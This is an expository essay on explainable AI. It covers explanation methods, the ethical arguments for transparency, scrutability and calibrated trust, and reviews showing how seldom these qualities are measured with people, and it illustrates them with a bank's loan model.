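# Measuring transparency, scrutability and calibrated trust in explainable AI

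## What explainable AI is and why it is judged by ethical standards

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that develops methods for giving people reasons for, or insight into, an AI system's outputs. MYCIN, a program from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could already list which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis. A modern neural network has no such rules. Its internal numbers come from fitting the network to past data, and an engineer can follow every calculation without learning why it produced one output rather than another. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, says this is because there are too many operations to survey and hardly any single one has a meaning that a person could identify. Such systems are called opaque, or "black boxes", and most XAI methods try to compensate for their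 opacity.

Suppose a bank rejects a loan application because a model puts the applicant's chance of repaying below the bank's cut-off. The applicant wants to know which facts counted, whether the bank has them right, and what would have to change for a second application to succeed. The loan officer, who may be free to overrule the model, wants to know whether it is wrong about this applicant. A regulator wants to know whether the bank's stated reasons are the real ones, and whether the bank treats groups of applicants lawfully. An explanation may not be the best tool for that last check. Krishnan (2020), whose argument Buijsman discusses, holds that the distribution of outcomes across groups is enough to find discrimination.

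Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments to that US act on why lenders must give reasons for refusing credit. According to that history, applicants benefit from learning that the problem was, for example, a recent change of job or too much existing debt, and not merely that they fell short of a lender's standard. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, lenders must disclose the principal reasons, these must match the factors they actually scored, and more than four are unlikely to help. Lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted, so they can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. They may also choose the reasons by comparing the applicant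 either with people who only just passed or with all applicants, and the two comparisons can identify different factors for the same refusal.

European law sets a stricter test than the American rule. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. The company might meet this test by telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result, but not by handing over the algorithm. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. A notice that reads "length of residence" could satisfy the American rule without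 satisfying the European one.

### The main kinds of explanation

*Feature importance* gives each input to the model (a "feature", such as income or debt) a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. The two best-known algorithms are LIME and SHAP. LIME takes one applicant's case and fits a simple linear model that agrees with the black box on that case and approximately agrees with it on cases close to it. The simple model's weights are the explanation.

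SHAP uses a rule from game theory for splitting a shared bill. Suppose the bank's model gives applicants 600 points on average and gives this one 520. With only this applicant's income fixed, the average output is 580; with only the debt fixed, it is 560; with both fixed, it is 520. If income is fixed first, it lowers the score by 20 points and debt lowers it by another 60. If debt is fixed first, it lowers the score by 40 points and income lowers it by another 40. SHAP averages over the two orders, so it attributes 30 of the missing 80 points to income and 50 to debt.

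Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, object that both methods produce rationalisations. A straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere, so the weights that fit one applicant will not fit the next, and neither set shows how the model itself works. Their objection concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. The geometry is surely right, but it matters less to an applicant who cares only about their own file, until they act on the advice. A large rise in income moves their case away from the point where the line touched the curve, and the weights may no longer hold.

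*Saliency maps* apply the same idea to images by shading the pixels that most influenced the output. A radiologist can see which part of a scan influenced the output, but not what about that part mattered. *Example-based explanations* present earlier cases that the model treats as similar, such as three past borrowers with comparable files who defaulted, and leave the reader to work out which similarities matter. A *counterfactual* describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the result, for example that the loan would have been approved if the applicant had €4,000 less debt. This is close to what the European court had in mind. However, many such changes usually exist, and someone has to choose which to report.

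A *confidence score* is a number, say 0.8, for how likely the output is to be right. It gives no reason for the output, but it helps the loan officer decide which files to check again, provided that about 80 in 100 outputs with that score turn out right. Finally, a large language model can write out *reasons in ordinary prose*. These can mislead because they read much like a letter from a human official, but they are another output of the model and may have played no part in the decision.

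### The three standards and the reasons behind them

People tend to judge explainable AI methods by three standards, each of which has competing definitions. A system is transparent when the people it concerns can find out how it works and what its outputs are based on. It is scrutable when they can examine its assumptions or behavior and correct it when it is wrong. Trust in the system is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs in a given situation.

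The most developed ethical argument for the first two comes from Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*. It rests on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and navigate their rules. People need this ability partly to plan their lives around rules, which is what writers usually mean when they appeal to autonomy. A borrower who does not know that the lender gives one debt ratio more weight than another cannot plan for it. People also need it to get mistakes and unfair treatment corrected. Vredenburgh limits the claim to hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid. Authority in them is unequal and knowledge is scattered, so those at the top may abuse their power or may not know enough about the interests and values of the people their rules affect. The claim applies beyond computers, because an ordinary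 bureaucracy can be just as opaque.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people may need more than their own data or evidence of wrongdoing to object to a decision; they may also need to know the reasons for it. Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw grounds for a discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and they could have the same evidence without seeing anything to object to, because they would not know why the employer thought the test was relevant.

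Accountability concerns the people who use a model to make decisions. Buijsman argues that a loan officer who has simply followed the model passes the blame to the system, and that if the system is opaque, nobody may be able to establish why it erred or how to prevent the same error.

Calibrated trust is meant to protect people from misplaced confidence, which Buijsman illustrates with experiments. Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, and they also spent less time and clicked less. Too little confidence is also a problem. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Participants got 55.5% right without assistance and 53.9% right with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, because they kept their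 own first answer in 72% of disagreements. Both experiments recorded what people did, not how they felt, so they provide only indirect evidence about trust. Buijsman thinks good explanations would correct both problems, but grants that studies of feature importance and counterfactuals have mostly found little or no improvement.

### Is transparency valuable in itself?

Turilli and Floridi (2009) argue in *The ethics of information transparency* that transparency is a "pro-ethical condition", which can enable or impair ethical principles but is not one itself. Some principles, such as accountability and informed consent, depend on information, while others, such as privacy, restrict its flow. Disclosure helps when it provides the information that the first group requires or explains the limits that the second imposes. It does harm when it is false, partial or excessive. Partial details can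 create a false sense of security. The accounts that Enron published before its collapse were comprehensible but untrue. Turilli and Floridi therefore want organisations to disclose how they produced their information along with the information itself.

Vredenburgh also treats explanation as a means, but as one that people cannot do without, which is enough to make it a right if the burden of providing it is tolerable. That condition is the hardest part of the argument to defend. A simple explanation may leave out what matters, a full one may be too difficult for the applicant to understand, and one tailored to each person would burden the decision-maker too much. Vredenburgh therefore requires only the high-level rules and the reasons for them, with free expert help in using them. An Australian programme for detecting welfare overpayments shows how much such rules can reveal. Its algorithm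 spread each person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year, and so sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Anyone who knew this rule could see the error without an explanation of any single decision.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that explanations sometimes secure a good that nothing else can, as when only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision. They think such cases are too rare and scattered to ground a right to an explanation, and that the popular versions of this right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to secure these goods. Babic and colleagues go further and hold that a reliable system whose effects people can justify deserves trust even if nobody can explain it. They imagine a perfectly transparent algorithm for allocating organs that marks patients down for driving a red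 sports car. Understanding this algorithm would destroy trust in it, but that is evidence only against the idea that transparency raises trust. Transparency is still valuable to a patient who learns of the sports car rule and stops trusting the algorithm, because it brings their trust to the right level.

By contrast, Colaner (2022) argues in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?* that unexplainable systems can be dehumanising, whatever their results, and that explanations are therefore valuable in themselves as well as useful. Brand and Nannini (2023) likewise find talk of rights too narrow in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* and describe explaining as a moral duty.

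The two camps disagree about the value of an explanation that changes nothing. The bank might give our applicant a full and faithful account in which the applicant finds no error, nothing to contest and no way to improve the next application. If transparency is only a means, it has achieved little here, but if Colaner is right, the bank has still avoided a wrong. So when a study finds that disclosure had no effect on objections or decisions, the finding counts against transparency's value as a means but not against its value in itself. Measurement can only settle claims about its value as a means, and that requires examining what people could do after a disclosure, not just recording that a bank made one.

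### The vocabulary of measurement

Trust is a construct, a property that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from observable indicators. A loan officer's answer to a question is one indicator, and how often the officer follows the model is another. In an invented example, the bank asks five officers to rate three statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Each statement is a questionnaire item, and items whose scores are added together form a scale.

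| Officer | "The model is dependable" | "I am confident acting on its advice" | "The explanation screen is easy to read" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 |

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 for how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 0.8 between the first two items and 0 between the third item and either of the others. When items correlate like the first two, researchers suppose that they share a common source, called a factor. Factor analysis is the technique for finding such groupings, and it is used on samples far larger than five. The third item, on readability, evidently measures something else.

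Reliability is the consistency of a scale's scores. Researchers usually measure it with Cronbach's alpha, though many now prefer a related measure, McDonald's omega. Alpha equals k/(k − 1) × (1 − S/T), where k is the number of items, S is the sum of the item variances, and T is the variance of the officers' total scores. For the first two items, S is 5 and T is 9, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 5/9), or 0.89. Adding the third item raises S to 6 and T to 10, which lowers alpha to 0.60.

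Validity is the degree to which an instrument measures the construct it is meant to measure, and a high alpha does not establish it. If the officers believed that their manager would read the answers, they might all praise the model, some more than others but each consistently across the two items. The items would then reliably measure willingness to please. One check is to let the officers watch the model fail on a run of files, after which a score that measures trust should fall. Even a valid score does not show whether trust is calibrated. Whether officer E's 9 out of 10 on the first two items is too high, too low or about right depends on how well the model performs, which a questionnaire given to officer E cannot measure.

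## How much has been measured, and why so little

Most papers on explainable AI report no questionnaire scores because they never tested their explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found tests with people in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. With a librarian's help, the team searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, for titles and abstracts that contained "XAI", or a word such as "explainable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning". They excluded review articles, workshop papers and anything not in English. Three people then scored each of the 253 papers whose title or abstract also had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Of these, 128 included a test with people, 109 did not, and 16 were off topic.

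The count of 128 is almost certainly too low. "User study" and "participant" were not among the search terms, so the search could miss an abstract describing a user study with 40 participants. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough check. Its search of five databases in May 2024 found 1,346 papers that, judging by their titles and abstracts, might be user studies of an XAI system. Of these, 274 concerned healthcare, and 82 of the 274 still qualified after a full reading. The review excluded another 967 because they came from other fields. If the same share of those qualified, the total would be about 370, nearly three times the count by Suh and colleagues. But 370 is only 2% of 18,254, and Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would raise their figure to just 7%.

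The denominator is the bigger problem. A search for "XAI" also finds philosophical arguments, and papers by scientists who used an explanation method to learn about proteins or the weather and had no user in mind. Suh and colleagues concede that these scientific papers may need no human test, because experts can check the discovery itself, but they suppose that such papers are a small minority. They point out that removing off-topic papers at the rate they found among the 253 leaves the result at 0.7%. That correction is weak, because they had already selected the 253 for mentioning tests with people, and a larger share of the other 18,001 is probably off-topic. A survey by Nauta and colleagues (2023), which they cite, uses a more informative denominator of 300 papers from leading AI conferences. One in five of those papers tested with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence.

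So 0.7% is a poor estimate of how often researchers test a method they present as helpful to people. The 109 papers that used the language of human evaluation in their abstracts but contained no such evaluation are more damaging. Some reported training the system on data from people or comparing its output with human labels, and others claimed that their method was explainable by design and needed no test. The 128 studies were not all good either. Many asked little more than whether participants found the method explainable, yes or no, or whether they preferred it to a rival explanation with obvious flaws such as grammatical errors.

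*Mapping the landscape of ethical considerations in explainable AI research* (Nannini, Marchiori Manerba and Beretta, 2024) examined how XAI papers use ethical terms. A Scopus search for papers on both XAI and ethics found 410, of which 237 passed screening and were read in full. Of these, 143 treated XAI and ethics separately and 17 were surveys. Of the remaining 77, 29 mentioned ethics only in passing, typically as a motive in the abstract or introduction, and 21 discussed principles such as transparency or fairness without working out how to put them into practice. Six used a thorough ethical analysis to design and assess an XAI tool. These figures count how papers treat ethics, not how many measure anything, but they help explain why so little has been measured. If a paper calls transparency an ethical requirement and never says what would satisfy it, nobody can test whether a system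 meets it.

*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed papers from AIES and FAccT, two major conferences on AI ethics, where more care might be expected. It found 241 papers that used the word "trustworthiness" and kept the 43 that did something definite with it, such as measuring or modelling it. Of those 43, 34 reported no explicit verification or validation, meaning objective evidence that a system has the qualities claimed for it. This standard is less demanding than questionnaire validity, since Mehrotra and colleagues were willing to count an ordinary survey.

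### How often researchers measure each standard

Two further reviews classify user studies by what they measured. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) covers 97 studies from five years of nine conferences on AI and on human-computer interaction. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 from the ACM and IEEE databases. The table compares their counts with those from healthcare.

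| Review | User studies | Trust | Transparency | Scrutability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and colleagues | 97 | 31 | No category; 22 measured self-reported understanding | No category; 15 concerned the detection of unwanted behaviour |
| Mangold and colleagues | 65 | 28 questionnaires | 7, and 18 questionnaires on "understandability" | 1 |
| Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues | 82 | 31 (29 in their list of studies) | No category; 33 measured understanding | No category; 4 measured "controllability" |

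Transparency has been measured more often than the table shows. The 18 questionnaires on understandability asked people how easily they could understand the system, and the 22 studies in the first row did much the same. Both measured perceived transparency, which is how well people say they understand a system.

Researchers rarely measure scrutability under any name, though the ratio of 28 to 1 exaggerates the gap. Mangold and colleagues searched only for papers that contained "trust", "cognitive load" or "engagement", with no equivalent term for scrutability. The healthcare count is fairer because Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues classified each question by what it asked rather than by its label. Their "controllability" category is broader than scrutability, since it covers people's sense that they can correct the system and their sense that they can filter an explanation or zoom in on it. Even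 so, it appeared in only four of the 82 studies. Eighteen of the 82 systems had interactive explanations, and researchers asked about control in only two of those.

The 15 studies of unwanted behaviour in the first row partly fill this gap. They concern explanations that may expose a fault, such as a model's reliance on a feature it should not use. Scrutability requires both finding a fault and getting the system to change. None of the three reviews has a category for contestability, the degree to which someone affected by a decision can challenge it and have it reviewed. The choice of participants may be one reason. In healthcare, 75 of the 82 studies involved people with medical training, while eight involved people with personal experience of the condition, mostly patients.

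Trust has been measured more than transparency or scrutability, but a study can measure trust without measuring whether it is calibrated. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues describe only one healthcare study of trust that tracked, from case to case, both people's trust and whether the model was right.

The order changes when one counts the qualities authors write about instead of those they ask participants about. In the 43 papers from the ethics conferences, authors named transparency most often, in 21 papers, and controllability in five.

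### Why the evidence is sparse and inconsistent

The three trust counts in the table use different definitions of trust. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define it as perceived confidence in a system's competence. Rong and colleagues add personal comfort with the system and a willingness to let it decide, and Mangold and colleagues also include behaviour, such as following a recommendation. Definitions of transparency vary too. Mangold and colleagues began with one from earlier literature, how much information a system provides about its internal workings. After reading the 65 studies, they replaced it with how clearly users see the link between the inputs and the decision. If our bank published 300 pages of technical documentation, it would do well on the first definition, but its users might still see no link between the inputs and the decision.

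Many terms besides these two have the same problem. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer scientists. One speaker, Timo Speith, had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating XAI systems across 160 publications, and many of these properties overlapped or were synonyms. Speith suggested that researchers should at least say whether people are supposed to understand the explanation, the output or the model.

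Even researchers who agree on a definition tend to write their own questions. Mangold and colleagues found that only 4 of the 28 trust questionnaires were at least partly validated, meaning that earlier research had tested at least some of the questions. The figure was 5 of 18 for understandability, 1 of 15 for satisfaction with the explanation and 0 of 7 for transparency. At the ethics conferences, Mehrotra and colleagues found three papers that measured trust or perceived trustworthiness with rating scales. Each paper used a different scale, and one used a scale its own authors had created.

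Suppose one bank asks its officers to rate "I trust the model" and another asks them to rate "I would act on the model's advice without checking it". If the averages are 4 and 3, the second model may deserve less trust, or the second question may simply be harder to agree with. A third team could settle this by repeating one study with the other's question. But Nava Tintarev told the Dagstuhl seminar that XAI has few replications, so a question written for one study may never be tested again.

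Cost explains much of the scarcity, and also why the existing studies are small. Rong and colleagues note that evaluating with people costs more than evaluating by computer, and the expense surely grows when the participants must be radiologists or pilots. Suh and colleagues found some papers with only two or three experts and many that recruited students. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies in the healthcare review, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of those acknowledged the sample size as a limitation. If 12 of 16 loan officers (75%) say they understand a model, the true share among all such officers could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 93%, even if the 16 are a random sample. A study of that size can show that a screen confuses nearly everyone, but it can seldom show that one explanation works somewhat better than another.

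Calibrated trust would be hard to measure even with more funding, because someone has to establish how much trust the system deserves, and Mehrotra and colleagues argue that no ground truth exists for this. Nobody knows what level of trustworthiness corresponds to a given accuracy or explainability score, or how to combine the two. Mehrotra and colleagues also find that researchers often confuse people's trust in a system with the properties that would warrant it, which leaves them nothing to compare that trust with.

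A narrow task with known answers avoids part of the problem. In the hotel review experiment, the researchers knew which reviews were deceptive. Lending is also a narrow task, but its answers are incomplete because, as Stumpf and colleagues point out, a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The lender can count defaults among the loans it granted, but the loan officer's trust in the model matters just as much for the refusals.

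The people who could solve these problems tend to work apart, so a team that can build a model may not know how to validate a scale or which standard the scale should serve. Rong and colleagues observe that researchers in machine learning and human-computer interaction treat XAI as separate subjects, and that even user studies cite research on cognition far less than research on algorithms. In a 2017 paper, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg urged the field to draw on the social sciences. Of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues selected, 11 cited that paper. Six of the 11 included a test with people, about the same proportion as in the rest, though 11 papers are too few to show whether the appeal had any effect. Work on ethics is similarly divided. Nannini and colleagues found that papers from philosophy, the social sciences and interdisciplinary work often engaged more fully with ethical theory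 than purely technical papers did.

Finally, some studies are described too poorly to use. Thirteen of the 128 papers with human tests that Suh and colleagues counted did not say how many people took part. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues discarded 19 healthcare papers because details of the study were missing, and Mangold and colleagues dropped papers when they could not trace what had been measured or how. These exclusions make the field look better than it is, because a review that finds few validated questionnaires has usually already left out the worst-documented studies.

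### Whether automated metrics could replace people

The shortage of human studies would matter less if automated tests could replace them. An engineer can check the faithfulness of an explanation that ranks debt as the most important feature by masking the debt figure and rerunning the model. If the score barely changes, the explanation was probably wrong about debt. The engineer can also check stability, meaning whether nearly identical applicants get nearly identical explanations. These tests are inexpensive and repeatable, and they have no participants who might try to please the researcher.

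They are also better for measuring faithfulness. An applicant who reads a list of reasons cannot tell whether those reasons are the real ones, and the better people understand a false explanation, the more harm it may do. Stumpf and colleagues therefore want researchers to establish that an explanation is technically sound before they show it to users.

Automated metrics are not enough, because they don't show whether an explanation helps the person who receives it. A bank could give an applicant 40 accurate weights and leave them with no idea what to do next, and masking features would not reveal this. Suh and colleagues compare an explanation to a signal, which can be sent without being received. Stumpf and colleagues report that "fidelity", "faithfulness" and "correctness" each have several definitions. Masking features also tests only explanations that rank features. Rong and colleagues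 add that different automated measures are hard to compare and that nothing guarantees they reflect what people prefer.

An automated score could stand in for participants if experiments had shown that it predicts how well people understand or use an explanation. Those experiments would themselves need human participants, and would have to be repeated for each kind of explanation and probably for each kind of user. Using models to simulate users, a cheaper option that Rong and colleagues suggest for future research, would require the same testing.

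Defenders of automated testing also say that participants are biased and that representative samples are hard to find. Suh and colleagues reply that researchers measure accuracy with standard datasets even though these contain human biases too. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but a biased sample is still a problem. Asking a few students a yes-or-no question may well produce weaker evidence than a careful masking test.

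The case is stronger for measuring both how people respond to an explanation and whether it is faithful to the model, but few researchers do. Only one of the 82 studies in the healthcare review measured whether the causes given in the explanation matched the model's reasoning. Unless the other teams had checked this elsewhere, their participants may have understood and trusted false explanations, and the results would not reveal it.

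## Deciding exactly what is to be measured

A researcher can test a bank's claim that its loan model is transparent only after someone has stated who should be able to do what, with which system, and how well. These choices come before any questionnaire, and they settle part of the ethical question, even if the people making them don't notice.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, describe four levels that social scientists distinguish when they measure something abstract. The background concept is everything people may mean by a word such as "transparency". The systematized concept is one explicit definition, which connects the word to things a researcher can observe. The instrument is whatever produces the scores, such as a test and its marking scheme, and the measurements are the scores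 themselves. Wallach and colleagues criticise machine learning researchers for often jumping from the background concept straight to an instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping by language models, define a stereotype only loosely, so the crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. A bank makes the same jump if it asks its officers to rate "the model is transparent" from 1 to 5, since officers who all answer 4 may mean different things.

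Writing the definition down separately also lets more people argue about it. Most loan applicants could object to a definition that leaves out what matters to them, even though few could find the flaw in a scoring rule. In an example from Wallach and colleagues, people with disabilities might point out that a definition of demeaning text doesn't cover text that calls them "inspirational".

### The seven aims of explanation

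Tintarev and Masthoff (2015), in *Explaining Recommendations*, identify seven benefits that explanations can bring to recommender systems, which suggest films or products. Tintarev (2023) briefly defined each in an inaugural lecture. Transparency means explaining how the system works, scrutability means allowing users to tell the system it is wrong, and trust means increasing users' confidence in the system. The other four are effectiveness (better decisions), efficiency (faster decisions), persuasiveness (convincing people to try or buy) and satisfaction (ease of use or enjoyment).

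An explanation can serve one aim at the expense of another. *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (2012) reports four studies with films and cameras in which tailoring explanations to each person made them less helpful for making good decisions, though it may have made people more satisfied. If a study reports only that its explanations were "good", readers therefore can't tell which aim they served.

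Trust, as the list uses the word, also differs from calibrated trust. For example, a patient who learns of the sports car rule rightly loses confidence in the organ algorithm.

### Rival definitions of transparency and scrutability

Researchers use "transparency" to mean what a system's maker discloses, what people understand, or what people feel they understand. *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems* (2024) divides it into objective transparency, meaning the system's actual algorithm, and user-perceived transparency. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations* (2020) makes a similar distinction because people may believe an inaccurate description of how a system works.

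Neither pair includes actual understanding. An applicant can receive a faithful explanation, feel satisfied with it and still draw the wrong conclusion. For example, someone who reads "length of residence" on a refusal notice may suppose that they have lived too long at one address. If transparency matters for the reason Vredenburgh gives, that people need to plan and to represent their own interests, then people need to actually understand the explanation. Disclosure is a means to that understanding, and feeling that one understands is at best weak evidence of it.

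A definition also has to state what people should understand. Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021), in *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, sorted 222 papers by the questions users were supposed to be asking. They found that transparency covered questions about which data and reasoning steps produced an output, whether an intelligent system was involved, and how its makers developed it. An applicant could know the answer to one of these questions but not the others.

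Eiband and colleagues take what they call a pragmatic view, in which the purpose of understanding is to help people use a system better. They contrast it with a normative view, which comes from law and ethics and often lacks detail on how to put it into practice. The pragmatic view suits the loan officer well enough, but the applicant does not use the model. A study that recruits only users will therefore miss the person on whose behalf most of the ethical arguments are made.

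Researchers agree even less on what scrutability means. *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (Kay, 2001) applies the word to the user model, the explicit record of a person's preferences, beliefs and other attributes that a system uses to adapt to them. Kay gives the example of Jane, who reads an electronic newspaper that selects stories for her. If it offers her news of a Flipper film, Jane should be able to find the entry that represents her interest in such films and see where it came from, perhaps her high ratings for other films about animals or her orders from an online service. Kay's strongest reason for making user models scrutable is that people should be able to feel in control.

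Tintarev and Masthoff's phrase, to "tell the system it is wrong", shifts the emphasis from inspection to correction. A bank could satisfy the literal wording with a comment box that nobody reads, so a usable definition must require corrections to have some effect. Eiband and colleagues found much the same concern in work on "debuggability", where users ask how they can correct a system's errors. A literature search for "scrutability" alone will miss this work.

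Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems*, use a different definition, calling an explanation scrutable if it corresponds exactly to the result, so that researchers can ask whether and how a different explanation would go with different recommendations. Two related measures need no participants. The probability of necessity is the share of recommendations that disappear when the model runs without the features named in the explanation, and the probability of sufficiency is the share that remain when it runs with only those features. If the bank's notices give debt as the reason for 100 refusals, and 70 of these become approvals when the model runs without debt, the probability of necessity is 0.7.

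That number measures faithfulness. Faithfulness matters to applicants because correcting a debt figure will achieve nothing if debt was not the real reason for the decision. But the number does not show that any applicant can find the debt figure or get it changed. If a bank published the number as "scrutability", it would be following an established usage but would still mislead most readers.

### Trust, distrust and reliance

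Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Earlier authors had defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See place these definitions in a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a loan officer may believe that a model is right about nine files in ten (a belief), feel comfortable with it (an attitude), plan to use it (an intention) and follow its advice (behaviour).

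Reliance is behaviour, and causes other than trust can affect it. An officer may ignore a model they trust because consulting it takes too long, or follow one they distrust because they have 60 files waiting. Reliance is therefore evidence of trust only if a study can rule out such causes.

In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024) examined 65 papers and found that researchers often use "appropriate trust", "calibrated trust" and "appropriate reliance" interchangeably. They define trust as appropriate when a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness equals its actual trustworthiness. But one of the papers they quote defines appropriate trust as the fraction of tasks on which participants used the model's prediction when it was right and did not use it when it was wrong. This amounts to the accuracy of participants'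 final decisions, so on a yes-or-no task, an expert who never looked at the model and got everything right would score 100%.

Lee and See define calibration as the match between trust and what the automation can do. They define resolution as how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity as how far trust attaches to particular functions or moments rather than to the system as a whole. If the bank's model is right about 95% of salaried applicants and 65% of self-employed ones, and the bank receives equal numbers of each, an officer who expects it to be right 80% of the time about everybody is calibrated on average but trusts it too little for salaried applicants and too much for self-employed ones.

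*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) offers a different definition, based on what causes trust. It argues that trust in AI always concerns a contract, a stated or implied expectation such as "the model is accurate" or "the model does not discriminate by race". A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. Someone trusts the model if they believe it can keep the contract and accept being vulnerable to what it does. Their trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness caused it, so that changing the model's ability to keep the contract could change the trust. If an officer trusts an accurate model because its screen looks professional, the trust is unwarranted, even if it has not yet caused harm. That trust may still be well calibrated, but it would stop being so if an update made the model less accurate and left the screen unchanged.

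Distrust, on this account, is a refusal to accept vulnerability because one believes that the system may not keep the contract, which makes it more than a lack of trust. It is warranted if the system's inability to keep the contract causes it. A study that counts only increases in trust would wrongly record a failure when an explanation leads officers to stop following a poor model.

Jacovi and Miller suggest measuring trust, making the model better or worse, and then measuring trust again. They take the size of the change as the level of warranted trust. This can't be quite right, since an officer who abandons an excellent model after one mistake would also show a large change in trust. The direction of the change is evidence that performance affects trust, but not that the new level of trust is correct.

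Their insistence on risk makes trust harder to study. They argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. They examined seven collections of text tasks commonly used to study explanations and judged that only two or three involved enough effort and risk for questions about trust to be meaningful. Students who play loan officers for an hour lose nothing when an imaginary borrower defaults. Real applicants risk refusal or a higher interest rate, but Jacovi and Miller speak of applicants' trust only where they can choose whether to use the model. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whom Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues quote, similarly reserves well-placed trust for people who understand what is proposed and can refuse it. Most applicants cannot refuse, so asking them whether they trust the model may only reveal whether they think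 it deserves trust.

### Can people trust a machine, or only rely on it?

Some philosophers would reject all these definitions because they think trust requires something that machines lack. Jacovi and Miller trace the distinction between trust and reliance to Annette Baier (1986), who used "reliance" for our attitude to inanimate objects, such as a stool that we expect to hold our weight. (This is not the behaviour that Lee and See call reliance.) We may feel betrayed when a person we trusted fails us, but not when a stool breaks, because we never credited the stool with intentions. In one definition from the review by Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, reasonable trust requires good grounds for confidence in another's good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference, but a credit model has no good or ill will towards anyone.

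Jacovi and Miller reply that "reliance" is the wrong word for people's attitude to AI systems, because people do attribute intentions to them. They may, but that does not answer the objection. A person can be furious with a chair they tripped over even though the chair has not wronged them. The reply also makes the classification depend on an irrelevant fact about the user. If two officers had the same confidence in the same model but only one thought of it as having a mind, only that officer would count as trusting it.

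A researcher can do most of the work without refuting this objection. Even if it is right, officers still have expectations about how often the model is correct, which can be too high or too low, and they still follow or reject its advice. Research on "calibrated trust" would become research on calibrated expectations, with the same measurements.

Claims about motives would have to change. Lee and See find that trust in automation has three bases: its performance, the process by which it works, and its purpose, meaning the use its designers intended. The objection does not affect the first two, which are facts about the machine. Purpose corresponds to benevolence between people, and an officer who agrees that "the system has our customers' interests at heart" is presumably expressing trust in the bank or the developer. Jacovi and Miller likewise treat trust that comes from trusting a developer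 as trust between people, which falls outside their definition. If a questionnaire adds such answers to answers about accuracy, the total does not measure trust in either the machine or its makers alone.

### Four levels for each standard

Most of the rival definitions differ in whether they concern a property of the system, a person's perception of it, what a person is able to do, or the outcome. The table applies these four levels to the bank.

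| Standard | Property of the system | Perception | Ability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The bank discloses the real reasons for a decision | Applicants say they understand the decision | Applicants can predict how a changed file would score | Applicants change the right thing or object on relevant grounds |
| Scrutability | Applicants can open their files, and corrections reach the model | Applicants feel able to correct errors | Applicants find an error and report it in a usable form | The bank reverses refusals that were due to errors |
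| Calibrated trust | The model is right at a known rate for each kind of applicant | Officers expect it to be right at some rate | Officers can tell its right outputs from its wrong ones | Officers follow good advice, reject bad advice and make better decisions |

A result in one cell does not establish the result in the next. Applicants may be able to find an error and report it correctly, but the bank may ignore them. They may also feel in control, which was Kay's main concern, because of a "dispute" button that does nothing.

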